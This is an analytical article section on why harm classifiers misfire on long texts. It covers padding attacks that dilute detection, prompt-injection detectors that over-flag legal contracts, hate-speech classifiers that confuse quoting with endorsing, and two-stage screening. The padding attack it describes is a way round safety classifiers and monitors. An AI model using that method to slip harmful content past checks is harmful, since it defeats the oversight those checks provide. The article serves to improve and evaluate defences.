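A classifier that judges by presence alone flags a text if any part of it looks harmful, so it wrongly flags more harmless texts as they get longer. If each harmless part independently has a probability p = 0.001 of looking harmful, the classifier flags 9.5 per cent of harmless texts with 100 parts and 63 per cent of those with 1,000.

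Keeping the rate at 1 per cent for 1,000-part texts requires a p of about 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 harmless parts. To be 95 per cent confident that p is that low, designers would have to test the classifier on about 300,000 harmless parts and find no mistakes. Designers usually lower p by raising the threshold, but this also lets more harmful parts through. In the table's invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful parts form two bell curves of the same width, with centres 4 standard deviations apart, and each harmful text contains one harmful part.

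| Parts in the text | Highest p that keeps false alarms at 1% | Harmful parts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 40% |

Setting a stricter threshold for longer texts makes the appending attack work again. In this example, padding a 10-part text to 1,000 parts would lower its chance of detection from 82 to 40 per cent, even though the classifier looks only at the highest-scoring part. Using the strictest threshold for every text would prevent this, but the classifier would then catch only 40 per cent of the short texts too.

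The parts of a real text aren't independent, because they share an author, a subject and a layout. If 1,000 parts fell into 50 groups of 20, and all the parts in a group always got the same verdict, the false alarm rate with p = 0.001 would be 4.9 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for independent parts. If all 1,000 always agreed, it would be 0.1 per cent. Dependence could in theory raise the rate instead, because if mistakes never occurred twice in the same text, every 1,000-part text would contain exactly one and be flagged. Clustering seems much more likely in practice, and it lowers the average rate by concentrating the mistakes on certain texts. A classifier that wrongly flags anatomical terms, for example, would repeatedly flag the same doctor's texts.

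### False alarms on long documents

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured false alarms on legal contracts by running eleven small classifiers, built to detect planted instructions to AI systems, on 683 commercial contracts and 510 from a public collection. Most classifiers read each contract in chunks of 512 tokens, and a contract counted as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. The median contract had 13 chunks. The table shows the share of unaltered contracts that each of five classifiers flagged.

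| Classifier | Commercial contracts | Public collection |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If every contract had 13 chunks and the chunks were independent, PIGuard's 8.6 per cent error rate on contracts would mean an error rate of about 0.7 per cent on chunks. That lower rate might look acceptable in a test on short messages.

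Length doesn't explain all of these results. The public contracts averaged 21 chunks and the commercial ones about 15, so if length were the only cause, the public ones should have caused more false alarms. They did for PIGuard, but ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1 flagged fewer of them. The deepset classifier flagged nearly every fragment once it was 16 to 24 tokens long, so it would have failed on contracts of any length. When Heimann and colleagues inserted 14 different passages into 60 contracts, the choice of contract accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores. They warn that people whose contracts are long or heavily formatted may get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

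Other tests show a clearer effect of length. The 20-head Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 82 per cent of very long harmless prompts but only 1.1 per cent of short ones. *TRACE* (2026) compares two detectors that check a language model's answer as the model writes it. On one test set, most of their false alarms were on the longest fifth of the harmless answers.

Dividing a text into fewer, larger segments gives the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake, but it allows more dilution within each segment. For most of the detectors in *LongPIBench* (2026), larger segments meant fewer false alarms and more misses.

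### Does hate speech stay hate speech whatever anyone adds?

Even a classifier that never misjudged a single part would be right only if a harmful part made the whole text harmful, whatever surrounded it. Gröndahl and colleagues argued for this in the case of hate speech:

1. Adding hateful material to ordinary speech "will" turn it into hate speech.
2. Adding harmless material to hate speech "may not" change its status.
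3. Detectors should therefore look for signs of hate and "remain indifferent to other features".

The claim that harmless additions "may not" change the status of a text is too weak to support the recommendation, because a detector that ignores every addition will be wrong whenever an addition does change it. In their conclusion, Gröndahl and colleagues make the stronger claim that hate speech "should not be transformed into ordinary speech by adding benign material", which would support the recommendation but is false.

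The sentence "I hate immigrants" is hateful as a post by itself. The following sentences contain the same words in the same order:

- "I hate immigrants," he shouted, and the police took him away.
- "I hate immigrants," says the landlord in chapter one, and the rest of the novel shows what that costs him.
- If you say "I hate immigrants", you should be ashamed.
- It isn't true that I hate immigrants.

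The news report, the novel, the condemnation and the denial are not hate speech. The news report and the novel only add words to the end of the original post, so a classifier that resists appended text must either flag both or miss the post. A classifier that resists words inserted anywhere must also flag the condemnation and the denial or miss the post.

The claim that hateful material always makes a text hateful is false if "hateful material" means hateful words, since a newspaper can print them in a report about a trial. If it means words that the writer uses to express hatred, the claim is plausible, but a classifier has to read the rest of the text to tell whether the writer is doing that.

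Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out that people need to mention harmful language in journalism, research, teaching, court documents, personal testimony and counter-speech, which answers and opposes hate. In tests on expert-written counter-speech, the false alarm rate was 20 per cent for Perspective's toxicity score and 9 per cent for GPT-4, with wide margins of error. Across counter-speech against hate and against misinformation, GPT-4's false alarm rate was 16 per cent where it had mistaken a mention for a use and 5 per cent where it had not.

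Some text is harmful even in a fictional setting. Instructions for a cyberattack are just as useful to an attacker if a character in a story recites them, so Google DeepMind's researchers were right to count requests for such stories as attacks when they tested the Gemini probes. The instructions are dangerous because of what readers can do with them, whereas whether a text is hate speech depends largely on the attitude the writer expresses.

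### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of tests for this kind of mistake. It has 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts worded much like the hateful ones. The researchers based the groups partly on interviews with staff at organizations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote someone to criticize them.

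The researchers tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications for some of the groups.

| Type of text | Correct verdict | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing statement | hateful | 91 | 81 | 99 | 10 |
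| Condemnation that quotes hate | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | harmless | 29 | 30 | 18 | 79 |
| Negated hate, such as "No … deserves to die" | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |

Perspective caught nearly all the dehumanizing statements, but it also flagged 84 per cent of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja did well on condemnation and negation mainly because it rarely flagged anything, and it caught only 9 per cent of the hateful texts overall.

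Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on "overly simplistic keyword-based decision rules". Gröndahl and colleagues used the smaller collection of tweets, with the same two merged classes, to train the CNN+GRU classifier that common words defeated almost completely. The designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but the two failures may have a common cause. A classifier trained on such data can learn which words are common in hate speech without learning how words in a sentence affect each other. It can then label a hateful tweet as harmless because of irrelevant added words, and a harmless tweet as hateful despite a relevant "no".

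Progress since then has been uneven. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that five widely used commercial moderation services still flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) ran HateCheck on three fairly small language models. The best, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, misclassified 94 per cent of the texts that quoted hate to oppose it. When the prompt added that some offensive content isn't hate speech, Mistral's error rate fell from 35 to 23 per cent on misleading harmless texts but rose from 21 to 29 per cent on hate speech with altered spelling. The instruction may have made the model more lenient in general instead of better at recognizing exceptions.

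Newer models do much better than Perspective did in 2020. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones ranged from 95.3 to 96.6 per cent. The same average for Perspective in 2020 works out at 69 per cent. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which they single out for its mistakes on quoted hate, flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate to condemn it, or 16 per cent. Its explanations described the offensive words as a quotation but still cited them as a reason to flag the text.

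HateCheck's texts average only nine words, so these results don't show how well the models would do if the condemnation came several paragraphs after the quotation. Some models may also have seen the tests during training, since HateCheck has been public for years. Melis and colleagues suspected that Llama 3 had.

A classifier that reads context can also make new errors, such as judging the same statement differently depending on which group it names. A rule that flagged a sentence pattern for every listed group would not have this inconsistency. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It missed "I really can't stand women like you," for example. In 22 of the 30 sentence patterns they examined for this model, it described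 the statement about women as personal or as not targeting the group, but described the same statement about another group as an attack on a protected group.

### Three kinds of label

Some labels, such as whether a file contains a working password, depend on a single part of the text. Labels for threats and hate speech do too, as long as that part includes whatever shows how the writer is using the words.

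Other labels, such as topic or overall sentiment, describe the whole text. Added text should affect these labels only if it is relevant to them. Adding three paragraphs of praise after one complaint makes a review more positive, but adding three paragraphs about railway history should not change its sentiment.

Detectors of machine-written text can also judge a text as a whole. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) analyses detectors that average a score over all the tokens. This average varies less by chance in longer texts, so the verdict is more reliable. The detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 29 per cent of human-written passages of ten tokens, using a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms on longer passages. Its main problem is therefore short harmless texts, unlike a detector that looks for any suspicious part, which has trouble with long ones.

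A third group of labels requires a classifier to weigh several parts of a text together. Li and colleagues call phishing detection "judgment-based" because a judge has to consider the sender, the links, the urgency and the tone, and no single one is enough to decide. For example, an urgent request to log in may come from a real bank. Without any attack, the specialized judge Jev caught 62 per cent of phishing emails and the three GLM models caught 77 to 81 per cent. Jev flagged 79 per cent of harmful requests in a task where it could check for listed hazards, but the texts in the two tasks were too different for the gap to prove that weighing evidence is harder.

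Added text can fool a classifier that weighs evidence if the classifier counts friendly sentences in an email's favour, because a spammer can write those. If the email claims to be from a bank, proof that it came from the bank's servers is much safer evidence, since nobody can supply it by adding words. Added text also doesn't remove suspicious links or false claims about the sender, so the classifier can still count those against the email.

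### What to ignore and what to read

When a label depends on one part of a text, a good classifier should ignore additions that have no bearing on that part, such as dictionary words, repeated text, an unrelated story or the small print from another company's newsletter. It must take into account additions that change who is speaking, what they are claiming or what they are talking about, such as "he shouted", "it isn't true that" or "at chess", which turns a death threat into a boast about a game.

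An attacker could also fool a classifier by falsely presenting an insult as a quotation or adding an insincere condemnation of it. But unless the added words are sarcastic or hidden, they usually change the message for human readers too. A harasser who adds "nobody should ever say this to you" weakens the insult in a way that adding fifty common nouns would not.

A system can meet both requirements by searching each part for possible harm and then having a more capable model read the suspicious passages in context. In the earlier example, a classifier with a false alarm rate of p = 0.001 per part caught 82 per cent of harmful parts. If a second model confirmed 1 per cent of the false alarms and 95 per cent of the correct detections, the system would have a false alarm rate of 0.00001 per part and still catch 78 per cent of harmful parts. A single classifier with its threshold raised to reach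 the same false alarm rate caught 40 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because passages that mislead one model are likely to mislead the other.

Heimann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the contracts that the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 had flagged. False alarms fell to zero with no loss of recall. Haiku's false-alarm rate alone was 1.67 per cent, which matches one contract in 60, so the zero probably comes from a small sample.

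The designer still has to decide how much context the second model should read. A collection of court documents may say on page one that its letters are evidence, while the letter containing the threat is on page forty. A model that reads only the neighbouring paragraphs will probably flag the collection, but letting it read all forty pages would also give an attacker more room to add text that misleads it.
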